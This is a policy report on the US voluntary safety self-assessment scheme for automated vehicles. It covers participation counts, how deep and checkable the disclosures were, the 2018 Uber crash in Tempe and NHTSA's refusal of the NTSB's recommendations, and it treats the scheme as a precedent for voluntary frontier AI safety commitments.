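# US voluntary safety self-assessments for automated vehicles as a precedent for voluntary AI safety commitments

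## Voluntary safety disclosure for vehicles and for AI

In voluntary safety disclosure, a government asks companies to tell the public how they manage the dangers of a technology, but leaves them free to decline. The United States has relied on it for self-driving vehicles since September 2017. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invites developers to publish a report called a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. Since 2023, governments have made similar requests of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The vehicle scheme began almost six years before the AI schemes, so its record may help show what they can achieve.

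The self-assessments cover vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5, and an ADS is level 3 or higher. At level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and at level 5 it does so everywhere. The self-assessments do not cover level 2 features, which steer and brake while a human watches the road.

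### Self-certification and recall

No federal official approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale in the United States. Under the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, reprinted in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), the agency writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Each standard sets a minimum level of performance and must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails to meet a standard in force. Under this system of self-certification, the manufacturer attests that the vehicle complies by giving the dealer a certificate and fixing a permanent label to the car. NHTSA states that it does not certify vehicles itself.

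The Act forbids a company to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. The agency can run its own compliance tests, which follow the procedures in the standards. In a notice on vehicles with novel designs, NHTSA (2020) reaffirmed that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if its design prevents the agency from running a test as written.

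Most of NHTSA's power over a vehicle therefore begins after the sale. If testing or an investigation leads the agency to an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect, it notifies the manufacturer, publishes the decision and hears the company's case. If its final decision is that the defect exists, it must order the company to notify owners and remedy the defect. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect on its own must also notify the agency and the owners. The Act defines defects to include flaws in performance as well as in parts and materials, so a vehicle that meets every safety standard can still be recalled. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 guidance that describes the self-assessment, NHTSA confirmed that this authority applies equally to an ADS.

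Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The recall dealt with the problem only after it had appeared on public roads. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the federal standards as "largely self-administered" and the recall power as limited and reactive. Recalls can also be slow. The largest in US history covered more than 63 million Takata airbags, and nearly 16 million of them still awaited replacement years after the 2015 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Software is easier to replace than an airbag, so a recall of an automated driving system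 would probably take less time.

### Why no federal standard tests driving

The existing standards cover vehicle equipment and its performance, including brakes, windshield wipers, defrosters, and the display that shows which gear the car is in. None of them addresses whether an ADS can drive. This gap exists because the federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle while the states licensed the driver, and an ADS is vehicle equipment that does the driver's job. States test human applicants before licensing them, but no federal agency gives the software a comparable test. Some states have introduced their own permits and reviews, and D'Agostino and colleagues consider California's procedures somewhat more robust than the federal ones.

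The federal government's main advance check therefore depends more on a vehicle's controls than on how well it drives. A company can certify a car with an ADS like any other if it has a conventional steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, but must apply for an exemption if it leaves out equipment that a standard requires. Under the commonly used grounds, each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. NHTSA can attach operating conditions to an exemption, which gives it some control beforehand. It is also proposing to remove several of the equipment requirements, including the one for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and each such change would reduce the number of vehicles that need an exemption.

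Writing a driving test into law is hard, partly because the test must be objective enough for a manufacturer to work out in advance whether its vehicle passes. A brake standard can specify a speed and a stopping distance, but good driving means responding well to an open-ended range of situations. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an early notice, NHTSA asked the public for ideas on how to define and assess ADS performance. Six years later, the federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, still recorded that there was no uniform approach to assessing these vehicles. NHTSA began work on performance requirements on March 10, 2026, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

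### Guidance and binding rules

Until that work produces a standard, federal expectations about automated driving rest largely on guidance, meaning government documents that recommend conduct but create no legal duty. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order whose breach carries a legal penalty. The wording usually shows whether a document is binding. The Vehicle Safety Act frequently uses "shall" and "may not", while the 2017 guidance repeatedly uses "are encouraged to". NHTSA called the guidance "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

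Safety standards and voluntary guidance also differ in how an agency makes and changes them. For a safety standard, NHTSA ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes comments and then allows at least 180 days before the standard takes effect, and the Act provides for judicial review. By contrast, NHTSA invited companies to use the 2017 guidance from the day it came out. That guidance replaced a year-old policy, and the agency now plans to replace it chapter by chapter, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. This speed suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets a later administration drop guidance with little effort.

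A developer that ignores the guidance and never publishes a self-assessment is still subject to recalls, the equipment standards and lawsuits over crashes. The guidance adds a request for information before anything goes wrong.

### How a self-assessment works

NHTSA lists the safety elements it considers most important. If a developer chooses to report on how it handles them, it picks the format and publishes the report, and NHTSA adds a link to its public index. Anyone who designs, supplies, tests or operates an automated driving system can take part, including software firms, shuttle operators and suppliers as well as carmakers.

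The 2017 guidance lists twelve elements: system safety; the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designed the system); object and event detection and response; fallback to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when something fails; validation methods; the human-machine interface; vehicle cybersecurity; crashworthiness; behavior after a crash; data recording; consumer education and training; and federal, state and local laws. For each element, NHTSA suggests that the developer state that it considered the element or that the element does not apply, and briefly describe its approach.

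NHTSA wanted summaries rather than long technical files. It advised companies to leave out confidential business information and said that a report need not describe every action taken on a safety element. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* includes a sample entry on crashworthiness for an imaginary level 4 vehicle. In it, the agency asks for summaries of crash simulations and physical tests, the benchmarks for testing, and protection for children and pedestrians. It sets no passing score and does not ask for the test data. Even so, in a later paperwork filing with the same title as the guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), NHTSA estimated that each report would take 600 hours.

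No step in the procedure can stop a vehicle from being tested or deployed. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a self-assessment before testing and deployment, but they do not have to publish one or, if they do, wait for a reply. NHTSA's index of the reports, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, carries a notice that a listing is neither federal endorsement nor approval. The reports are officially meant to show the public, and the states in particular, that companies are considering safety and talking to the Department of Transportation, to encourage industry norms, and to build public trust, but not to prove that a given vehicle is safe enough.

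Self-assessment is easy to confuse with self-certification because the names are similar. Companies are required to self-certify that they meet a fixed standard, and they can be penalized if the certificate is false. Self-assessment is voluntary and involves no set standard. The guidance sets no penalty for an inaccurate self-assessment, although general laws against deceiving consumers or investors still apply.

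A self-assessment also requires much less than a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence and states what remains unknown. D'Agostino and colleagues note that independent bodies evaluate safety cases in the nuclear and maritime industries. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, described in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), would require a safety case, a safety management system at the manufacturer and monitoring after deployment. The United States voted for the regulation on June 24, 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The vote did not make it US law, since each country still has to decide whether to adopt it.

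### Voluntary commitments on frontier AI

Governments have mostly asked frontier AI companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no penalty of their own if the company breaks them. Leading developers made such commitments to the White House in July 2023, and a wider group made more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments included publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from the most capable models.

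A vehicle safety self-assessment mainly describes what a developer already does, so the natural check is whether it is accurate. An AI commitment is a promise about future conduct, so outsiders have to check whether the company kept it, perhaps years later and under commercial pressure that nobody foresaw. Vehicle developers also wrote their self-assessments under a statute that already let a regulator order recalls. No US agency had a comparable power to recall AI models when the AI companies made their 2023 commitments.

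### Five questions for comparing the schemes

Despite these differences, the same five questions apply to vehicles and to AI. They concern participation, depth, verification, durability and the effect on binding rules.

Participation is the share of eligible companies that took part. Calculating it requires a count of active developers as well as a list of published reports. That count might come from state testing permits, crash reports or a regulator's own survey. For its 2025 filing, NHTSA compiled a list of companies that could write a self-assessment. Publication dates also matter, because a report that appears after deployment cannot inform the decision to allow that deployment.

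Judging a report's depth requires reading it, because a report can mention all twelve elements without including anything an outsider can test. Better signs of depth are test results, the thresholds a system had to meet, accounts of failures, and limits precise enough to compare with where the vehicles actually drive. The equivalents in an AI company's framework are the evaluations it runs, their results, and the finding that would make it hold a model back.

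Verification means that someone other than the discloser checks whether a statement is true or a promise was kept. Good evidence of verification would be a named reviewer with access to the underlying data who is free to publish an unwelcome conclusion; a link in a government index is not enough. Crash records and recalls can reveal a weakness that a report omitted, but they concern the vehicle and provide no check on most of the report's claims.

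A scheme is durable if it outlasts changes of government and company policy. The main evidence is successive versions of the guidance and of the companies' documents, along with withdrawals and broken links. NHTSA keeps a list of self-assessments whose links it removed because they were no longer active, including Uber's and Lyft's. A program's continued formal existence can be misleading, since it may stay on a government website long after companies have stopped using it.

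The effect on binding rules is the hardest of the five to establish, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the voluntary scheme. Delay would be suggested by statements from officials or companies that cite the scheme as a reason to hold off, and by requests like NHTSA's in the 2017 guidance, which strongly encouraged states not to write its recommendations into law. A binding rule that reused the definitions, methods or data of the voluntary phase would suggest that the scheme helped prepare for regulation. The planned federal requirements may be an example, because they center on "behavioral competencies", a term the 2017 guidance used for the ability to handle ordinary traffic. But the guidance drew on a list of minimum competencies from California PATH, a research program, so the term could have reached the new rules independently of the self-assessments.

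## Who filed safety self-assessments and what they disclosed

### The count of filers

Waymo was the only participant in the scheme's first months. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said in an early January 2018 press release, *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, that no other developer had published a report. Ford and General Motors followed that year. Laing (2018) found in *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* that the total was still three in September, a year after NHTSA issued the guidance.

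By February 2019, the government had recognized twelve companies for releasing self-assessments. NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* lists Ford, General Motors, Nuro, Nvidia, Uber and Waymo, along with six companies added since late 2018: Apple, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, Navya, Starsky Robotics and Zoox. Uber was not among the three companies that had filed by September 2018, six months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, so its self-assessment came too late to inform any decision to allow that car on the road.

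News coverage of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated the Tempe crash, gives two later counts. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported the board's figure of 16 filers in November 2019, and FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* put the number at 23 in 2020. NHTSA made its own count in October 2024 and published it in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025).

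| Date | Companies that had filed | Comparison group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 1 | 49 holders of California test permits | 2% | Consumer Watchdog |
| September 2018 | 3 | 55 holders of California test permits | 5% | Laing |
| February 2019 | 12 | none given | – | NHTSA |
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 holders of California test permits | 26% | Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
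| 2020 | 23 | 66 holders of California test permits | 35% | FreightWaves |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 developers on NHTSA's own list | 46% | NHTSA |

The shares based on California permits are rough because filers and permit holders are different populations. A company could publish a self-assessment without testing in California. Some filers built trucks, for example, and the state did not then allow tests of heavy automated trucks. A company could also hold a permit before it had much to describe. Of the 49 permit holders in January 2018, only 19 had to send the state a report on failures of their technology during 2017. So 26% probably overstates the share of permit holders that had filed by November 2019, but it may understate the share of developers with serious test programs that had done so.

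John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog ignored this difficulty when he told Laing that a working program would have produced 55 assessments, one for each permit holder. His broader point still holds, because the three filers would be a minority under any plausible correction.

NHTSA's 2024 count of developers is a better denominator for the share that filed. The agency merged its index of self-assessments with California's list of permit holders and the list of companies that had reported crashes under a federal order, then removed companies no longer operating in the United States. That left 59 developers, including all 27 filers (46%). Two of the filers had only a web page, and the links for four others no longer worked. Excluding those six lowers the share to 36%.

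NHTSA had expected far more reports than it received. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks the public for information, even when answering is optional, and it must estimate how many replies it will get. In its *Supporting Statement* for the 2018 application, NHTSA estimated 60 companies a year, although only 45 had registered to test in California at the time. In its *Supporting Statement* (2021), it cut the estimate to 20 a year, assuming that 60 companies would each publish once every three years. By its later count, companies published 12 reports from 2022 through 2024. For the 2025 renewal, NHTSA assumed four a year. The current approval runs until April 30, 2028.

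Companies still publish new reports. Einride, a Swedish company that makes cab-less driverless trucks, published one in March 2026, according to *Voluntary safety assessment by Einride AB published for cab-less autonomous heavy-duty trucks* (Awan, 2026). In August 2026, NHTSA had 26 live entries on its index and a separate list of nine companies whose links it had removed.

### Companies that stayed out

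Neither list included Tesla, Honda, Toyota or Hyundai. NHTSA promises only to do its best to update the index when it learns of a report, so it could miss one, but it is unlikely to have missed reports from carmakers of this size for years. The index does include Motional, Hyundai's joint venture with the supplier Aptiv.

When Laing asked carmakers about their intentions in 2018, Honda replied that it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future." Hyundai said it would not release anything then but would keep monitoring the matter. Toyota said it had tried to be transparent with NHTSA and would continue to explore filing. None of the three gave a reason for not filing. Volkswagen said it was concentrating its development and testing in Germany. It promised a report when it began testing and deployment in the United States, and has since filed one.

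Cost probably doesn't explain the gaps. In the 2025 renewal, NHTSA estimated that the 600 hours of work on each report would cost about $70,600, a trivial sum for a global carmaker. A company might worry that plaintiffs would quote its report after a crash, though none of these carmakers mentioned that to Laing. They may simply have seen little to gain. Federal officials argued at the time that polls showing public unease about self-driving cars should push companies to publish, but a company with no automated vehicle on sale in the United States had little reason to reassure the public.

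That argument does not fit Tesla in 2026. The driver-assistance features on the cars it sells to the public are level 2, so the scheme does not cover them. The Cybercab is different because it has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began deploying a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. As of August 2026, NHTSA's index listed no self-assessment from Tesla.

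On the day of the launch, the agency opened an audit of the process and technical data behind Tesla's certificate that the Cybercab meets the federal equipment standards. It could do so because the law requires the certificate. Tesla had not filed a voluntary self-assessment, which would have described how the car drives, so the agency had no such document to audit.

### Entries that went stale

BMW and Bosch both published self-assessments, Bosch by February 2019 and BMW in 2020, but as of August 2026 the index listed neither company among its live or removed entries. One of these two missing reports is among the fullest. Adding both companies to the 35 on the two lists gives at least 37 filers over the life of the scheme.

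Some of the live entries belong to projects that have ended. Apple gave up its car project in 2024, and Nuro bought the truck developer Ike in 2020. The index still listed Apple and Ike in August 2026, without distinguishing them from companies whose vehicles were on the road. The nine removed entries include Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, which closed, but NHTSA said it removed the entries because their links had stopped working, so an abandoned project can stay on the list as long as its web page survives.

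Companies also have no duty to revise their reports. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared for the 2025 renewal, that companies should publish as often as their developments warrant. It knew of no company that had updated a full self-assessment since the scheme began, though two had added an appendix and some kept their safety information on web pages that they might revise from time to time. Developers change their automated driving software constantly, so an unrevised report soon describes a system no longer in use.

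The claim that no company had updated its report seems inconsistent with NHTSA's own breakdown by year. The agency dated no reports to 2017, one to 2018 and one to 2019, although Waymo had published its report in 2017 and the Department of Transportation had named twelve filers by February 2019. Perhaps the staff recorded the date of whichever version the index linked to in 2024. If so, several early filers had replaced their reports without the agency noticing. Either way, NHTSA was not keeping a reliable history of the reports it had requested.

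### What the agency asked companies to describe

NHTSA published a sample entry for only one of the twelve safety elements, crashworthiness. It suggests that the developer summarize crash tests and benchmarks and explain how the design draws on industry best practice and the developer's internal standards. If the seating is unconventional, the developer would also state which directions of impact it considered and how the vehicle protects people in a rollover. For children under 12, the developer would describe how the vehicle detects a child and where car seats and boosters go.

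Crashworthiness is one of the easier elements to write about, because engineers have crash-tested cars for decades and federal standards already cover occupant protection. Validation is much harder, because the developer has to explain how it knows that the software drives well and has no federal test to cite. NHTSA also offered no sample for the validation element.

Under the agency's guidance, validation tests should demonstrate that the system copes with ordinary traffic, avoids crashes, and falls back safely when something goes wrong. Developers may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and may do the testing themselves or hire a third party. The agency specified no minimum number of miles or scenarios and no maximum rate of failure. Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, complained that the guidance gave developers no metrics for judging whether they had met its safety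 goals. Readers of the self-assessments have no such metrics either.

Companies could choose their own format, and Aurora (2022) organized its report around five "pillars", including proficiency, resilience and trustworthiness. To compare it with a rival's report that followed NHTSA's twelve elements, a reader must first work out which pillar covers which element. In an opening letter, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, cited more than 40,000 road deaths a year and said the company would not choose between saving lives and delivering value.

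### What an outsider could check

Readers disagreed about how much the companies disclosed. Simpson called the first three reports slick marketing brochures, although they were 33 to 44 pages long. Becic found some reports detailed and technical and others no better than brochures. In *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, the Eno Center for Transportation judged that the reports had generally become more informative over time and placed BMW's among the most thorough.

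These are the impressions of individual readers, who did not score the whole set of reports against common criteria, so we cannot say what proportion contained test results or thresholds. The closest academic study, *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021), examines which ethical issues the industry concentrates on, not whether an outsider can test the companies' safety claims.

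A report's overall thoroughness may be of little help in comparing companies on validation, as BMW and Waymo show. BMW's report covered a level 3 system for limited-access highways. A driver could look away from the road but had to stay awake and take over when prompted. Safety depends on that handover, and BMW's longest section covered the interaction between driver and car. On validation, BMW wrote that it was running "numerous studies with subjects unfamiliar with automated driving."

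Using beginners is sensible, since most buyers would be beginners too. But "numerous" is too vague to check, and the sentence includes no result and no standard for failure. BMW gave the time allowed for the handover only as "several seconds". At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 29 meters a second, so it would travel about 200 meters farther in ten seconds than in three. The Eno Center for Transportation noted that other companies' reports had not specified a handover procedure either.

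Simpson had dismissed Waymo's report as a brochure when it was the only one available. In it, Waymo wrote that it "conducts extensive testing on public roads, a closed course, and in simulated driving." "Extensive" is as vague as "numerous", but outsiders could check part of this claim because California's binding rules had created a public record. Companies had to report crashes within ten days and report each year on when their technology had failed, so outsiders could compare Waymo's account of its road tests there with those reports. For the simulations and the closed course, readers had to take the company's word. BMW's report was fuller, but it did not give outsiders a firmer claim about validation to check.

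The other early reports also mix claims that outsiders could check with claims they could not. Ford wrote that it had two people in every test vehicle, and General Motors made a similar statement. Anyone who saw a test car with only one person in it would have known the company's statement was wrong. To check Ford's assurance that these people went through "rigorous training and certification", an outsider would need the training records and a standard to judge them by. General Motors promised to keep its human testers until the vehicles were "capable of safe, fully driverless operation", but that phrase does not define how well a vehicle must perform to count as safe. The company also presented its vehicles as a way to reduce congestion but, as Traffic Technology Today pointed out, did not explain how.

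### Data for independent evaluation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, raised with NHTSA the problem of checking the self-assessments. NHTSA sought comments in October 2024 on renewing the scheme and received three. One was about vehicle lighting, and another came from the NTSB, which repeated its view that the reports should be mandatory and that NHTSA should evaluate them.

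The third came from Eric Teoh and a colleague at IIHS. They were pleased that the scheme would continue, but objected that it did not ask companies how they would collect and share data for independent evaluations of real-world safety, which could support or contradict a company's own account. They wanted NHTSA to have each company "describe how and where they will make crash and exposure data publicly available", separately from the crash reports that California and the federal government already required.

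Exposure data are records of how much the vehicles drive, and ideally where and in what conditions. Researchers need the mileage to turn crash counts into crash rates. The proposal would have kept the scheme voluntary and the companies' methods private, while giving outsiders the information to test the companies' claims.

NHTSA did not dispute any of this. It thanked IIHS for the analysis and called it a valuable resource for future work, but declined to make the change on procedural grounds. The agency explained that the contents of a self-assessment follow the 2017 guidance, and that renewing the paperwork did not include revising that guidance. NHTSA added in its supporting statement that no such revision was under way. It also said IIHS had not commented on the burden estimate, and gave this as a reason to leave that estimate unchanged.

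In the 2017 version of the policy, NHTSA dropped the 2016 section on data sharing and three of the original fifteen elements: privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. IIHS was partly asking the agency to restore something it had already removed.

A revision of the guidance has since begun. In *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, Fischer (2026) expects the new version to cover remote operation, over-the-air software updates, interactions with emergency responders, and safety management systems. She does not list data for outside researchers.

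### Common terms and public operating limits

The reports made companies easier to compare in some respects. In 2018 Traffic Technology Today compared Waymo, Ford and General Motors and found that all three were testing level 4 vehicles inside a mapped area of a city and planned robotaxi services, with no immediate plans to sell the vehicles to individuals. The companies expected to stay on city streets at under 40 miles an hour at first, and service in snowy northern cities would probably come later.

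The magazine could describe all three in the same terms, such as "operational design domain", because the companies had written their reports to follow the same guidance. NHTSA and the engineering bodies supplied most of these terms, so the reports did more to spread them than to invent them.

The descriptions of operating conditions are probably the most useful thing the companies disclosed. Cities can use them to learn roughly where to expect the vehicles, and outsiders can compare them with what happens on the street. A robotaxi on a freeway would be outside the limits that these three companies described in 2018. Other limits were vaguer. BMW wrote that its system would work when weather and environmental conditions let the sensors "operate without impairment", which nobody outside the company could determine from the weather alone.

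It is less clear who used the information. In 2018 NHTSA wrote that states planned to review a company's report before granting a test permit. By 2025 it wrote in its supporting statement that states do this, but in its Federal Register notice it wrote only that some states "may consider" the reports. It named no state in either document. NHTSA also said its own researchers use the reports as a starting point for meetings with developers, where they learn more about the companies' safety cases. The public index does not include what they learn in those meetings.

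The agency's index of links to the self-assessments received 33,832 page views between January 2018 and late December 2020, or about 31 a day. The agency did not report how many people opened an assessment.

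## The Tempe crash and the call for mandatory, evaluated reports

Uber had not published a self-assessment when one of its test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating how the company ran its tests. Its findings make it possible to compare what went wrong with what a self-assessment would have covered.

### The crash

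The vehicle, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was traveling at 45 miles an hour when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

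With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. After that second, it would brake at the maximum force Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the crash, not just soften the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented or softened the collision, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

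The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its operators, and its failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road at that spot while impaired by drugs.

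### How Uber supervised its tests

Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did the safety manager's job without experience in safety management.

About five months before the crash, the group cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, which had been the second person's job, and the smaller crews let Uber put more vehicles on the road. The change also removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the phone use.

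Cameras in the vehicles filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the operator had completed the same trip 73 times and had glanced at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

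### Uber's self-assessment came after the crash

Uber published its self-assessment on November 2, 2018, seven and a half months after Herzberg's death. The AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing* said it was 70 pages long and part of an effort to win approval to resume testing. Uber returned to public roads on December 20, with two people in each vehicle, Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

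Uber's report compared well with others of the time. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018), five companies had published before Uber, and Uber's report stood out for its discussion of how to measure performance. In Safe Autonomy's *Uber ATG safety report* (2018), the safety researcher Philip Koopman found "a lot more detail than we've been seeing in general". But Uber had unusually strong reasons to be open because it had to regain regulators' trust after a death, so its report is weak evidence of what companies disclosed under the scheme in ordinary times.

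*Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber filed an update that August and promised to publish more safety information. NHTSA later wrote that it knew of no full updates. It may have counted Uber's update as an appendix or overlooked it.

### What a truthful report would have revealed

Uber could have published an accurate self-assessment in early 2018, at the level of detail NHTSA suggested, without revealing that its software did not expect jaywalkers or that supervisors rarely watched the video of the vehicles' operators. It could have written that its vehicles used lidar, radar and cameras to detect pedestrians, that cameras also monitored the operators, and that the company banned phone use. It could also have described at least three weeks of training, including practice with motorized dummies that stood in for jaywalkers.

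A longer and franker report might have exposed the technical weaknesses. The one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the system's handling of jaywalkers all fall under elements on NHTSA's list, such as object detection and fallback. Uber had deliberately chosen the delay and disabled the brakes, so it could have disclosed both. An expert reader would probably have asked what would happen if the operator was not watching the road.

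The supervision failures were less likely to appear. None of the twelve elements is specifically about who in a company is responsible for safety or how often managers check on test operators. NHTSA only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate". Uber could not document for investigators how often it had checked the video, so it could not have given the public an accurate figure.

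A safety self-assessment could also have become outdated within weeks. Uber moved from two operators per vehicle to one in September and October 2017, just as NHTSA's guidance came out, so a report published that September could have described a two-person crew.

### The NTSB's criticisms and recommendations

The NTSB criticized the federal government for having no means of finding out whether any developer tested safely. Reporting was voluntary, NHTSA published no evaluation of the reports it received, and the guidance contained little on how to achieve its goals and no measures of success. The NTSB did not claim that a self-assessment would have saved Herzberg.

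The board blamed these features for the uneven quality of the reports. Becic said some of them "read like marketing brochures", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Board member Jennifer Homendy suggested that the guidance, subtitled "A Vision for Safety", be renamed "A Vision For Lax Safety".

The NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA two recommendations on December 11 and asked for a response within 90 days. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

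- H-19-47 asks NHTSA to require every entity that is testing a developmental automated driving system on public roads, or intends to, to submit a safety self-assessment report to the agency.
- H-19-48 asks NHTSA to set up a process for the ongoing evaluation of those reports, and to determine whether the plans include "appropriate safeguards" for testing on public roads. Where a vehicle has an operator, the safeguards must include adequate monitoring of that person's engagement.

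Both recommendations concern systems still in development, so a company might argue that they don't cover a finished commercial robotaxi. Neither expressly requires NHTSA's approval before testing starts, though the board discussed approval in its accident report. Becic later told a conference that approval would be "a minimal safeguard", FreightWaves reported.

### Three meanings of verification

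H-19-47 would let NHTSA verify that a report exists, and H-19-48 concerns whether the plan in the report is adequate. Neither specifies how NHTSA would verify that the report is true.

Checking that a report exists achieves little by itself. From March 2018, Arizona required developers testing vehicles with nobody inside to acknowledge in writing that they met certain conditions. When the NTSB reported in 2019, the state had no process for checking these statements. Uber had not needed to send one, because its vehicles always carried an operator.

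Making self-assessments mandatory would not have ensured they were true without a separate check, as a crash in Las Vegas shows. Keolis North America, the operator of a driverless shuttle, had to file a declaration with NHTSA to import the vehicle. In it, Keolis stated that trained attendants would always be positioned where they could take control. The shuttle was in a minor collision on its first day of service, and investigators found that the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* used the case to argue that NHTSA's picture of careful preparation before road tests was "probably unrealistic".

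An adequacy review addresses a different failure, in which a company accurately describes an inadequate safety measure. Uber could have stated truthfully that it relied on one operator to handle emergencies, and a competent reviewer could have objected that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. The reviewer would have needed expertise and the authority to object, but not access to the company's records.

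Uber's drug-testing policy would probably have passed such a review. It required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, but the operator in the Tempe crash never took one, even after the crash. Although drugs played no part in how she drove, the example shows that a company can have a sound written policy and not follow it. To detect this, NHTSA would have needed inspections or company records, and H-19-48 mentions neither.

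### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA (2020) answered on March 6, within the 90 days. Acting administrator James Owens wrote that the agency shared the NTSB's concern about road testing but did not believe that requiring reports "would be appropriate at this time".

Owens's main reason was that NHTSA knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate the information for safety. The agency and the developers were still working toward "objective and practicable" measures. In the meantime, NHTSA considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. Owens also pointed to the guidance, the reporting template and the technical help that the department already gave states. He promised to revisit the recommendations when there was more understanding and consensus, and asked the NTSB to classify the response as acceptable.

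There was indeed no consensus on evaluation criteria, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still describes a lack of one. A hasty measure can also do harm. California requires developers to report how often their systems disengage, and the NTSB noted the criticism that this could tempt a company to keep a system engaged when it should hand over control. A federal review without sound criteria might also give the public false confidence.

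But this reason applies only to judging whether the reports were adequate. NHTSA could have required companies to file reports, as the NTSB recommended in H-19-47, without first agreeing on how to score them. It could also have checked some factual claims, such as the number of operators in a vehicle. Owens did not argue that NHTSA lacked the legal power or the staff to do either.

Even for adequacy, NHTSA's reason was not strong enough to support its position. The board had conceded that there was no standard measure of how well a system perceives the road, and argued that reviewers should therefore consider all the relevant safeguards together. The safeguards missing in Tempe were mostly ordinary, such as a second person in the car and a supervisor who watches the video. Reviewers could have started with the road-testing guidelines that SAE International issued in 2015, three years before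 the crash, which covered operator training and oversight but set no performance criteria.

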